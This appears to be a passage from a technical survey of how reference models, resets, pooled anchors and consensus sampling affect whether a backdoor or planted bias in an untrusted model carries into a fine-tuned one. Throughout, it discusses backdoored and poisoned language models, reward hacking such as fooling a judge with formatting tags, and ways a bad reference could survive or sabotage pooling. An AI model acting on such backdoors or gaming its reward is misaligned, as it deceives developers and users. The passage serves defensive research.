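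Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, replaced these jumps with an exponential moving average. After each step, the reference's weights become $\eta$ times their old values plus $1-\eta$ times the policy's weights. This is a soft update with $\eta=1-\alpha$, applied to reinforcement learning. They also showed that its stability depends on $c$, the product of the learning rate, $\beta$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to a change of weights in a given direction. If $c$ exceeds $\eta$ in some direction, the gap between policy and reference oscillates, and if it exceeds $1+\eta$, the gap grows without limit.

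Their equations also show what a moving anchor does to drift. If the reward keeps pushing in one direction, the policy settles into a steady motion at a fraction

$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+c}$$

of the speed it would have with no penalty. With $\eta=0.99$ and $c=0.09$, that is one tenth. With a fixed reference, $\eta=1$ and the fraction is zero, so the policy stops where penalty and reward balance. A moving average therefore limits how fast a policy leaves its starting point but not how far it goes. The faster the reference follows, the closer the method comes to having no anchor, because the KL penalty exerts no force when policy and reference agree.

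Zhang and Ba's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% using ordinary GRPO. On HotpotQA, which involves answering questions with a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. They also changed how they estimated the KL penalty, so the moving average accounts for only part of these gains.

### What remains after many rounds

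The formula for the optimal policy shows what a series of resets does to an inherited disposition. Call the original model $\pi_0$, and suppose that training converges fully before each reset. The first round gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. The second round uses $\pi_1$ as its reference, so

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

and after $k$ rounds with the same reward

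$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0\,e^{kr/\beta}$$

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and point out that it equals the optimum of a single round with the penalty weight reduced to $\beta/k$. In theory, then, resetting the reference five times is the same as keeping the original and reducing the penalty to a fifth, and the original model always remains a factor in the product.

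Suppose the original shows some disposition 90% of the time, and $\beta=1$. The outcome depends on how the reward treats it:

| Rounds completed | Reward lower by 1 | Reward indifferent | Reward higher by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 77% | 90% | 96% |
| 2 | 55% | 90% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 90% | 99.9% |

Resets help a great deal when the reward disfavours the disposition. In the earlier example, a backdoor fired 99% of the time, and training with $\beta=0.1$ and a reward gap of 0.2 reduced this only to 93%. Five such rounds, resetting the reference after each, would bring it below 0.5%, provided the trigger appears in the training prompts.

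When the reward scores two responses equally, resetting the reference doesn't change the model's preference between them. In the ideal case, a planted preference for one of two similar products would keep its original strength after a hundred rounds. Real training is noisier, so the preference might drift either way, but nothing would push it towards neutrality.

A developer can also change the reward between rounds. The exponent then becomes the sum of the rewards used so far, divided by $\beta$. If someone discovers an unwanted disposition after the third round, a corrected reward can start to counteract it in the fourth. But a small bias shared by all the rewards also adds up over the rounds.

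### Do resets do more than weaken the penalty?

If resets only amounted to a smaller $\beta$, there would be little reason to use them. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. A large reward model played the part of the human judges. It labelled the preference pairs used to train a second reward model, and the policy trained against that second model. The large model then judged the finished summaries against human-written ones, so the experiment could separate real improvement from reward hacking. They reset the reference every 200 steps and tuned $\beta$ for GRPO with and without resets. The policies won these shares of the comparisons:

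| Model | Before training | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the smaller Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, above the larger one trained with a fixed reference. They made no real difference to the strongest model. TR-DPO stayed within two points of ordinary DPO throughout. This mostly doesn't contradict Gorbatovski and colleagues, whose own results for Pythia on this task were mixed and whose large gains came from Llama 3.

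No fixed value of $\beta$ matched the resets on Pythia 1B. When Ackermann and colleagues compared a run with resets against a run with a suitably weaker penalty, the two earned similar rewards from the model used in training, as the formula predicts, but the large model rated the run with resets much higher. They also tried keeping the original reference and dividing $\beta$ by the round number, which has the same ideal optimum as resetting at every round. This beat a constant $\beta$ but did worse than resets. The path that training takes therefore seems to matter as well as the ideal optimum.

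Their explanation is that a sharp peak in the reward usually marks an error in the reward model, because real quality seldom changes so abruptly. For example, a reward model might give a wrong answer a high score only when it has one particular format, so that a small change makes the score drop sharply. A policy on a broad, flat peak is less likely to be exploiting such an error.

Measurements on Pythia 1B fit this account. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank. As it did, small random changes to the weights reduced the reward less, and the reward model's error on the policy's current outputs fell. A reset at that point anchors the next round in a region where the reward model is fairly accurate. Longer rounds should therefore work better, and they did, although rounds of 400 steps were impractical for routine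 use. This is a reason to keep training after the reward stalls, whereas Liu and colleagues treated a stall as a signal to reset.

The theory behind the explanation is less rigorous than the measurements. It assumes that outputs vary continuously and that the distance between two outputs can be measured, which is difficult for text. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a flat optimum can still be wrong. That matters for inheritance because the reward is completely flat with respect to any disposition that doesn't affect it, so searching for flat optima would not move a policy away from that disposition.

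Resets did less well in a second task, where models followed general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset and GPT-4.1-Nano judged their answers. Ackermann and colleagues added two methods without a reference model: training with no penalty, and gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients directly.

| Training method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
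| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, resets did not beat a fixed penalty. The accuracy of the reward model may explain this. Two more runs of the whole 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline each used a new reward model. In one, resets lost to the fixed penalty by 22.3% to 25.1%. In the other, which had the most accurate reward model of the three runs, resets won by 42.4% to 38.5% and also narrowly beat gradient regularisation. Three runs are few, but it makes sense that resets would help when the reward is reliable, since each reset ties the policy more closely to the outputs that the reward model scores highly.

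### Drift without a fixed limit

A fixed reference gives the developer a known point to measure from, and the policy is penalized for its full divergence from that point throughout training. A reset removes that accumulated penalty. In the example of the disposition that falls from 90% to 5.7% over five rounds, no round moves the policy more than 0.12 nats from its current reference, and the five moves add up to 0.42 nats, but the final policy is 1.96 nats from the original. The sum of the per-round divergences does not limit the total because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

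The drift in that example is an improvement, but the same process can amplify an error in the reward. Suppose the original model shows some bad habit 1% of the time, and an error in the reward model adds half a unit of reward for it. With $\beta=1$ and a fixed reference, the habit rises to 1.6% and stays there. With resets, it reaches 11% after five rounds and 60% after ten. If the developer then fixes the reward model so that it neither rewards nor penalizes the habit, training against the original reference would bring the rate back to 1%, but training against the latest reference would keep it at 60%, because that reference already shows the habit at that rate.

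Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, observed something close to this. They ran four rounds of preference training on a 410-million-parameter model. In each round, they collected new comparisons of the current policy's responses, trained a new reward model and then trained the policy again. A much larger reward model stood in for the human judges. They compared three ways to begin a round:

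- **From the original.** The policy returns each time to the model it had before any preference training.
- **From the last policy.** Training picks up where the previous round ended, and the penalty measures from there.
- **From a point in between.** The new starting weights are an average of the previous round's starting weights and its final weights.

Returning to the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the last round exploited the reward model again in the second round, and their average score from the large model did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Their outputs had also become less varied, which left reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to reward. Starting from an average gave steady improvement, especially with a larger reward model, but could not fix the worst runs.

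These policies failed even though the developers had fresh data and a new reward model for every round, which ordinary resets lack. But the KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the damage probably persisted more through the models' own weights than through the anchor. A stronger penalty within each round might have prevented some of the damage.

The most stable procedure begins every round with all of the original model's dispositions, which is awkward for a developer who distrusts that model. Wolf and colleagues also note that the procedure limits how much the policy can gain, because each round starts over.

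### Resetting back towards the start

An older reset method, from *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023), does nearly the opposite of ProRL. It keeps a moving average of the policy's weights. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average, then sets the average back to the initial model.

The average starts each cycle at the initial model and lags behind the policy, so replacing the policy with the average moves the policy partway back to the initial model. If the average keeps 99.5% of its old weights at each step and a cycle lasts 200 steps, the initial weights still make up 37% of it at the end of the cycle. The policy loses some of what it has learned but recovers quickly, because the average has retained the rest.

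Elastic Reset was designed to achieve more reward with less drift than a KL penalty allows. It did so on a small translation benchmark and a task of writing positive film reviews, and it improved a technical question-answering chatbot built on LLaMA-7B. These results are attractive if the starting model is trusted.

If the initial model is untrusted, averaging its weights back in may preserve more of its behaviour than a KL penalty does. The penalty acts only on the training prompts, whereas changing the weights affects the model's behaviour on every prompt. If ordinary training weakened a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the data, averaging could restore some of it. No experiment has tested this, but it follows from the fact that the method acts directly on the weights.

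### Training with no anchor

Resets gradually weaken the reference's constraint on the model, and dropping the reference removes it entirely. In the formula, an unlimited number of rounds has the same effect as a penalty weight of zero. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the reference. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the projects that left out the KL term and still did well. Tests in another project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, indicated that the penalty was unnecessary in large runs and kept responses from growing longer.

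Liu and colleagues replied that such findings often come from models with no earlier fine-tuning, and that a small penalty still helps a model that already reasons well. The survey contains a counterexample in Skywork-OR1, which also began with a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, this one with 7 billion parameters. Skywork-OR1 found that the penalty held the policy so close to its reference that scores on a mathematics competition stopped rising. Light-R1 and Logic-RL, however, kept the penalty and reported substantial gains. Ackermann and colleagues note that, among larger models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without the penalty and Kimi K2 was trained with it.

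The type of reward explains some of the disagreement. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with two kinds of reward. When a program checked the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.9% accuracy without a KL penalty and 72.4% with one. When a small language model graded them instead, the policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty. The 0.5-billion-parameter model in the same experiment had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. A KL penalty kept the larger model's accuracy at 55.5%.

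This supports the penalty more strongly than the earlier test on Llama-3.1-8B, in which every setting led to similar reward hacking. The tasks differ, and a mathematics problem has a correct answer that the judge had access to. Still, the result shows that a reference can prevent a collapse, though not reliably.

Gradient regularisation offers some of that stability without a reference. After computing the usual gradient, the training software shifts the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two shows how the gradient's size changes with the weights, and the update then favours weights where the gradient is small. In one experiment, the second computation raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses. With the language-model judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter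 policy reached 67.8%, twelve points higher than with the KL penalty.

Removing the reference eliminates one of the three ways a model can inherit dispositions, since no anchor remains to restore a disposition that training has reduced. The model can still inherit them through its starting weights and the training data, and the pull towards pretrained behaviour that Ji and colleagues measured came through the weights alone.

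## How can several reference models be combined so that one bad one does not decide?

Combining several separately trained reference models keeps an anchor in fine-tuning while reducing its dependence on any one model. How much this helps depends on the rule used to combine their probabilities. Under some rules, one bad model keeps about a third of its influence. Under others, it can block a good response to which every other model gives a high probability. Every rule also relies on the models not sharing the same fault, which the next section examines.

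### Several penalties amount to one

The most direct way to use several references is to penalise the policy for departing from each of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the $i$-th reference, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives the exact solution. Expanding each divergence leaves the policy's own term unchanged and adds up the logarithms of the references, so that

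$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{geo}})-\log F(x),\qquad \pi_{\text{geo}}(y \mid x)=\frac{\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\alpha_i}}{F(x)}$$

$F(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of $\pi_{\text{geo}}$ sum to one. It does not depend on the policy, so training against several references is the same as training against their normalised geometric mean. The optimal policy is the usual one with $\pi_{\text{geo}}$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

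Training software can average the references' log-probabilities for each sampled response and use the result wherever it would have used a single reference's log-probability, so it never has to compute $F(x)$. The term $-\log F(x)$ is still useful because it measures how much the references disagree about a prompt. It is zero when they agree and grows as they diverge, and no policy can avoid this part of the penalty.

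If the penalty uses forward KL instead, the references combine into their arithmetic mean, or mixture. Sampling from the mixture is equivalent to picking one reference at random and sampling the response from it. The mixture therefore covers every response that at least one reference might give, whereas the geometric mean excludes any response to which even one reference assigns zero probability.

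### Three references, one of them bad

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and three reference models have equal weight. One model has a backdoor and gives the bad response a probability of 0.9, while the other two give it 0.000001. The first column of results below shows how several pooling rules combine these probabilities, after rescaling so that the two responses' probabilities sum to one. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal.

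| Pooling rule | Bad response (0.9, 0.000001, 0.000001) | Good response (0.000001, 0.9, 0.9) | Favoured product (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.000006 | 0.00002 | 0.73 |
| Minimum | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.83 |
| Median | 0.000001 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If the reward did not distinguish the two responses, ideal training would leave the policy misbehaving on covered prompts 30% of the time with a mixture as the reference, and about once in 5,000 responses with the geometric mean.

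The geometric mean does well here only because the other two models give the bad response such a low probability. With two possible responses, it averages the models' log-odds, so an extremely low probability outweighs a moderately high one. If the two sound references gave the bad response a probability of 1% instead of one in a million, the geometric mean would give it 9%, the harmonic mean 6%, and the median 1%.

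In the second case, the bad model suppresses a good response that the others favour. The median keeps that response's probability at 90%, while the geometric mean cuts it to 4% and the harmonic mean reduces it to almost zero. With either mean, a saboteur could make a policy less capable or stop it from giving a particular warning.

In the last case, the bad model has a planted preference for one of two similar products, and the sound models are indifferent between them. The harmonic mean and the minimum do worse here than a plain mixture, because they let one model block a response, and the bad model gives the rival product a probability of only 10%. Rules that look the most cautious against a rare, dangerous output can therefore amplify a common bias.

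The median resists all three, but only while most of the references are sound. If two of the three reference models were bad, the median would follow them.

### Multi-Reference Preference Optimization

Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, worked on the same objective before anyone had published its exact solution. They replaced it with a lower bound that they could solve. The average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, and applying this to the references' reciprocal probabilities gives a penalty at least as large as the true one. The anchor for the new objective is the harmonic mean:

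$$\tilde{\pi}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)=\left(\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i}{\pi_i(y \mid x)}\right)^{-1}$$

The MRPO method replaces the single reference in the DPO loss with a combination of several. It was designed to pass on knowledge from several models, not to guard against a bad one. Because the preference data is fixed, the developer can calculate the references' log-probabilities in advance, so training takes little more compute than ordinary DPO.

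Le and colleagues compared MRPO with DPO on chat versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, each with about 7 billion parameters. With Llama as the policy and Mistral as the second reference, MRPO raised accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 93.9% to 97.2%, from 94.4% to 97.0% and from 54.8% to 61.3% on three small datasets, and by three to five points on three large ones. When they instead trained Mistral, the stronger model, with Llama as the second reference, the gains on the large datasets were about a point or less. With all three models as references, the average score on six standard benchmarks was about one point higher than with DPO, whichever model they trained.

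The accuracy figures may overstate the method's benefit. A pair counts as correct if training raised the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference, more than that of the other response, and each method used its own reference. Part of the gain could therefore come from the pooled reference rather than the policy.

A later paper, *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025), scored the policy on its own by checking whether it gave the preferred response a higher probability per token than the rejected one. Wu and Echarghaoui trained a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters with seven reference models of 0.5 to 14 billion. On a safety dataset, six of the seven references, each used alone in ordinary DPO, gave better results than every method that combined all seven. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback,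 only one multi-reference method beat single-reference DPO, and the margin was within the noise. MRPO with its original weights failed within the first five batches of every run on UltraFeedback.

Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference mostly keeps the policy's output coherent, and that the policy learns nearly everything else from the preference data. They used one small policy and 5,000 training pairs per run, so this may not hold at larger scales. If it does, pooling references would add little capability, but a developer could also switch to a different reference without losing much. Neither study planted a hidden disposition in a reference, so neither measured protection against one.

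### What clipping does to the disagreement

Reference models from different families can give the same text log-probabilities that differ by hundreds of nats. In ordinary DPO the policy starts equal to its reference, but a second reference can differ greatly from the policy at the first step. Le and colleagues found that this made the loss very large and sometimes infinite.

Their remedy is to clip. Call the model that the policy starts from $\pi_1$. For every other reference, MRPO forces the log-probability of a response into the range

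$$(1+\epsilon)\log\pi_1(y \mid x)\;\le\;\log\hat{\pi}_i(y \mid x)\;\le\;(1-\epsilon)\log\pi_1(y \mid x)$$

MRPO's clipping splits a total allowance $\epsilon_{\max}$ between the two responses in a pair, with the larger part going to the response that the references assign lower probability. On the hardest of the small datasets, with Llama and Mistral as references, accuracy was 45% without clipping and 61% with $\epsilon_{\max}=0.1$, compared with 54% for DPO. Tightening the allowance to 0.01 lowered accuracy to 55%, since the method then barely differed from DPO. Mistral was the more useful second reference, although it destabilised training without clipping. With another version of Llama in its place, training was stable even without clipping, but the best gain was only two points.

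For a developer worried about inheritance, clipping removes most of the reason to pool, because the initial model determines the outcome, as it would with a single reference. Suppose the backdoored model in the example is also the policy's starting point. With $\epsilon=0.1$, which is more than either response would receive, clipping raises the other two references' probability for the bad response from 0.000001 to 0.89. The pooled probability is then 0.885, slightly below the bad model's 0.9. If the policy instead starts from one of the sound models, clipping brings the bad model's probability close to theirs, and the pooled probability stays near 0.000001.

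MRPO's weights can also favour a biased model. They depend on how strongly each reference separates the two responses in a pair, regardless of which one it rates as more likely. In the product example, the two sound models give both products the same probability, so their weights are zero and the biased model gets all the weight. Wu and Echarghaoui object to these weights on statistical grounds, because they are calculated from the same pairs the policy trains on. They suggest setting the weights from held-out data, which would help here only if that data exposed the bias.

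### Asking for help instead of choosing

The minimum performs badly in the table partly because its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. In the backdoor example, the smallest probabilities are 0.000001 for the bad response and 0.1 for the good one. They add up to about 0.1, so rescaling multiplies the bad response's probability by about ten. The pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose does not rescale. It leaves the remaining 90% unassigned and asks a human for help with that probability.

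Like the ideal learner in their theorem, the imitator considers many possible models of how trusted people act. At each step it ranks them by weight, which is each model's probability given the data so far. It keeps each model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models it kept gives that action.

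The guarantee has two parts. Suppose the true model of the people has prior weight $w$, and $\alpha$ is less than $\delta w$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true model never drops out of the set. As long as it stays in, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would, and so for any policy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{imitator})\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{people})$$

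A policy that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the people. An ordinary imitator does not guarantee this. If the people would never take some action, a policy with a finite penalty will never take it either. The guarantee holds as long as one model in the set is right, whereas the median needs a majority to be right.

The drawback is that the policy sometimes has to ask for help. If the plausible models disagree completely, the imitator assigns no probability to anything, and the policy cannot act. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, so that probability can exceed any fixed level, such as 10%, only a finite number of times. They also accept that a policy kept this close to human behavior may miss out on some of what a superhuman system could do.

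No one can yet build this imitator, because it has to weigh too many models. A handful of trained references could replace the full set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. They would want a strong argument that the ensemble includes every relevant possibility. Three language models trained on much the same text are unlikely to meet that standard.

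### Consensus sampling

The rules so far all produce an anchor for training, so the coverage condition limits them. Pooling at deployment avoids that limit because the developer keeps all the models running and combines their probabilities for each user prompt.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give an algorithm for combining models and prove a limit on its risk. Its inputs are $k$ models, the number $s$ of them that the developer assumes to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds $R$. The developer does not need to know which models are safe.

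1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it write a complete response.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to that response.
3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest values divided by the average of all $k$.
4. After a rejection, start again. After $R$ rejections, abstain.

In the backdoor example, with $s=2$, the bad response has an average probability of 0.3 across all three models but only 0.000001 across the two that give it the lowest probability. If the bad model proposes this response, the algorithm accepts it about three times in a million. The good response has averages of 0.7 and 0.55, so the algorithm accepts it 79% of the time.

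The chance that any one round outputs a given response works out to the average of its $s$ smallest probabilities. Take any set of responses that someone might consider unsafe. Added up over that set, those averages cannot exceed the average risk of the $s$ safest models, and with $R$ rounds the total is at most $R$ times as large:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe output})\;\le\;R\times\text{average risk of the }s\text{ safest models}$$

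Nobody has to define the unsafe set or recognise an unsafe response. This matters because some unsafe outputs, such as an image with a hidden message or a program with a planted vulnerability, can be provably impossible to detect by inspection. To escape the guarantee, an attacker has to plant a backdoor in more than $k-s$ of the models.

The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes abstains. Let $Z$ be the sum, over all possible responses, of the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities. Each round produces an output with probability $Z$, so the algorithm abstains after $R$ rounds with probability $(1-Z)^R$. In the example, $Z=0.55$, and five rounds bring abstention below 2%. The chance of a bad output is then about two in a million, within the guaranteed limit of five in a million. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on both the abstention rate and the worst-case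 risk.

The limit is useful only when the safe models give unsafe responses very low probability. In the product example, the safe models pick each product half the time, so the limit rules nothing out, and the responses the algorithm returns favour the planted product 62.5% of the time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a set of unsafe outputs cannot represent harms that appear only as a disparity across many responses. The limit also applies to one prompt at a time, so risk can build up with repeated use.

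They also considered the median. If a majority of the models are safe and agree often enough, the median has a similar limit on risk, but no one knows an efficient way to sample from it over whole responses. This problem may not arise in training, because the policy writes the responses and the references only have to score them. A developer could use the median of the references' log-probabilities in the KL penalty. Neither Le and colleagues nor Wu and Echarghaoui tried this.

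*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* reports two small experiments. In one, two sources produced ordinary images with the model Janus-Pro-7B, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none in 30 prompts at any setting, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With 30 prompts, however, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%. The two ordinary sources were also the same model sampled twice, so they agreed perfectly, which separately trained models would not do. The other experiment used artificial sources of 64-bit strings, and the algorithm suppressed longer hidden messages more strongly.

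### Why real language models rarely agree

Consensus sampling can answer more often when its models overlap more, meaning that they give the same responses more similar probabilities. Kalai and colleagues measure overlap by taking the lowest probability that any of the models gives each response and adding these up. The total ranges from 0 for models with no response in common to 1 for identical models. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2 with each other, the abstention rate is at most $0.9^R$ after $R$ rounds, or 12% after 20 rounds.

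Language models can overlap far less than that on long responses. Suppose two models differ only in how they choose between two punctuation styles, with one splitting 50–50 and the other 60–40. After 1,000 independent choices, their overlap is at most 0.6%. If the third model is hostile, consensus sampling could then need more than 200 rounds to answer even half the time, and the limit on its risk would be more than 200 times the safe models' own risk. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues that found little overlap even between models trained by identical methods.

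The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because a good model tends to continue in the style of the text so far, so small differences don't necessarily keep accumulating. Overlap is also much higher for short, constrained answers, such as yes or no, a chemical formula or a person's name. For longer text, the paper suggests training models to stay close to a shared standard distribution, which would reduce abstention but also make the models less independent.

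*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) eliminates abstention. Its method, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same $R$ rounds but keeps the rejected responses. If every round fails, it shortlists up to $s$ of the responses that came closest to acceptance. It then returns the shortlisted response with the largest total probability under the $k-s$ models that assign it the highest probability.

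This adds a term to the limit on risk:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe output})\;\le\;R\times\text{average risk of the safe models}+(1-Z)^R\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially with $R$. That is reasonable when overlap is substantial. When overlap is tiny, $(1-Z)^R$ stays close to 1, and the method offers little guarantee in just the cases where consensus sampling would have abstained. With three models and $s=2$, the final choice from the shortlist also depends on the single highest probability that any model gives, which one bad model can inflate.

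The new method answered every request, but it released an unsafe model's output roughly twice as often as consensus sampling. When safe models were in the majority, its reported "safe rate" was 82.9%, compared with 20.4% for consensus sampling. The safe rate is the share of requests answered with a safe model's output, so every abstention lowers it, and consensus sampling abstained 71.8% of the time. That leaves about 8% of requests in which consensus sampling returned an unsafe model's response, compared with about 17% for the new method. When the unsafe models colluded, the figures were about 16% and 32%. The experiments simulated unsafe models by altering the safe models' probabilities, so these rates are weak evidence of how either method would handle a real backdoor.

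### Agreement token by token

Another response to low overlap is to compare models one token at a time. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) does this and then trains a single model on the result, so only one model has to run at deployment. It first objects that a KL penalty towards several references reduces a bad model's influence but never blocks it completely. If one of two references doubles the probability of some token and the other leaves it unchanged, the geometric mean still raises that probability by at least 41%, and the mixture raises it by 50%.

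The method starts with several datasets from different suppliers, any of which might be poisoned, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each. These copies then jointly write new responses to the training prompts, using a consensus rule to choose each token, and a fresh copy of the base model is trained on those responses. One rule uses the lowest probability that any of the fine-tuned models gives a token. A second, called base-relative, changes a token's probability from the base model's only if every fine-tuned model moved it in the same direction, and then by the smallest of those changes. In the product example, if the base model gives the products equal probability, the minimum rule selects the planted product 83% of the time and the base-relative rule selects it 50% of the time.

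In the simplest test, two datasets taught an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught it to begin with a different unwanted word. The final model kept the joke in 94% of 320 responses and never produced either unwanted word. Consensus sampling on whole responses abstained on all 64 requests, because each model almost always started with its own word and so gave the other's responses almost no probability. Comparing tokens instead let the models drop the disputed word and continue the response.

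Harder tests gave similar results:

- **Hidden preferences.** The datasets passed on a liking for pandas or eagles through lists of numbers that never mentioned an animal. The final model, trained with the base-relative rule, named those animals only about half a percentage point more often than the base model. It kept the joke in 86% of responses.
- **Medical advice.** Four models learned to classify users' requests, and one to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The final model gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of test responses, even when three of the four had learned to. It classified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model.

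Requiring unanimity has the weakness shown for the minimum in the table. When only three of four datasets taught the joke, the minimum removed it from all 128 test responses. A quorum of three, which uses the third-highest of the four probabilities, restored the joke in 104 of them and still produced none of the unwanted words. With three references, a quorum of two is the median. But a quorum lets through any fault that enough models share. In the medical test, a quorum of three gave bad responses in 1 of 80 cases when one model had learned bad advice, 13 of 80 when two had, and 36 of 80 when three had.

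Choosing token by token also gives up the proven limit on risk. Consensus sampling rescales probabilities once, over whole responses, and can abstain. A rule that rescales at every token can raise the probability of a bad response a little each time, and over a long response those increases multiply.

The larger restriction is that every model in the procedure, including the final one, starts from the same base model. The method removes dispositions that individual datasets introduce, but not those already in the base model, because all the copies share them and the base-relative rule is designed to return to the base model's behaviour whenever the copies disagree. Narang and colleagues also warn that one supplier posing as several could manufacture the agreement that the method relies on. They built their own datasets to differ in their faults, and in the medical test, models with the same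 role differed only in their random seeds.

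## Do separately trained reference models fail separately?

Language models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, so pooling several references gives less protection than it would if their mistakes were independent. No study described here has measured how often separately trained models share a hidden disposition. The closest evidence comes from ordinary errors, data-poisoning experiments, and attempts to dilute backdoors by averaging models' weights.

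### How a common cause limits a vote

Suppose each of three reference models has a 10% chance of carrying a certain backdoor, and the pooled reference follows the majority, as the median does. If the three chances are independent, two or more models carry the backdoor with probability

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3=0.028$$

Now suppose that half of each model's risk comes from a cause common to all three, such as a poisoned dataset that every developer used. This cause has a probability of 0.05, and when it occurs, all three models carry the backdoor. When it doesn't occur, each model has a separate risk $q$ of about 0.053, which keeps its total risk at 10%. The probability of a bad majority is then

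$$0.05+0.95\left[3q^2(1-q)+q^3\right]\approx 0.058$$

Adding more models helps far less than it would if the risks were independent:

| Number of references | Bad majority, independent risks | Bad majority, half the risk in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Adding more models never brings the last column below 5%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that the voters face a situation in which each is more likely to be wrong than right. Letting a response pass only when all three references favour it doesn't help much either. The risk of passing a bad response is then 0.1% with independent causes, but still 5% with the common cause.

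The calculation assumes that every compromised model has the same backdoor. Attackers working separately would probably choose different triggers, so their models would rarely misbehave on the same prompt. The risk from separate causes is therefore lower than 2.8%, and most of the remaining risk comes from common causes.

### Programs written apart, with the same faults

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority's output. This should be highly reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

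Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested 28th program.

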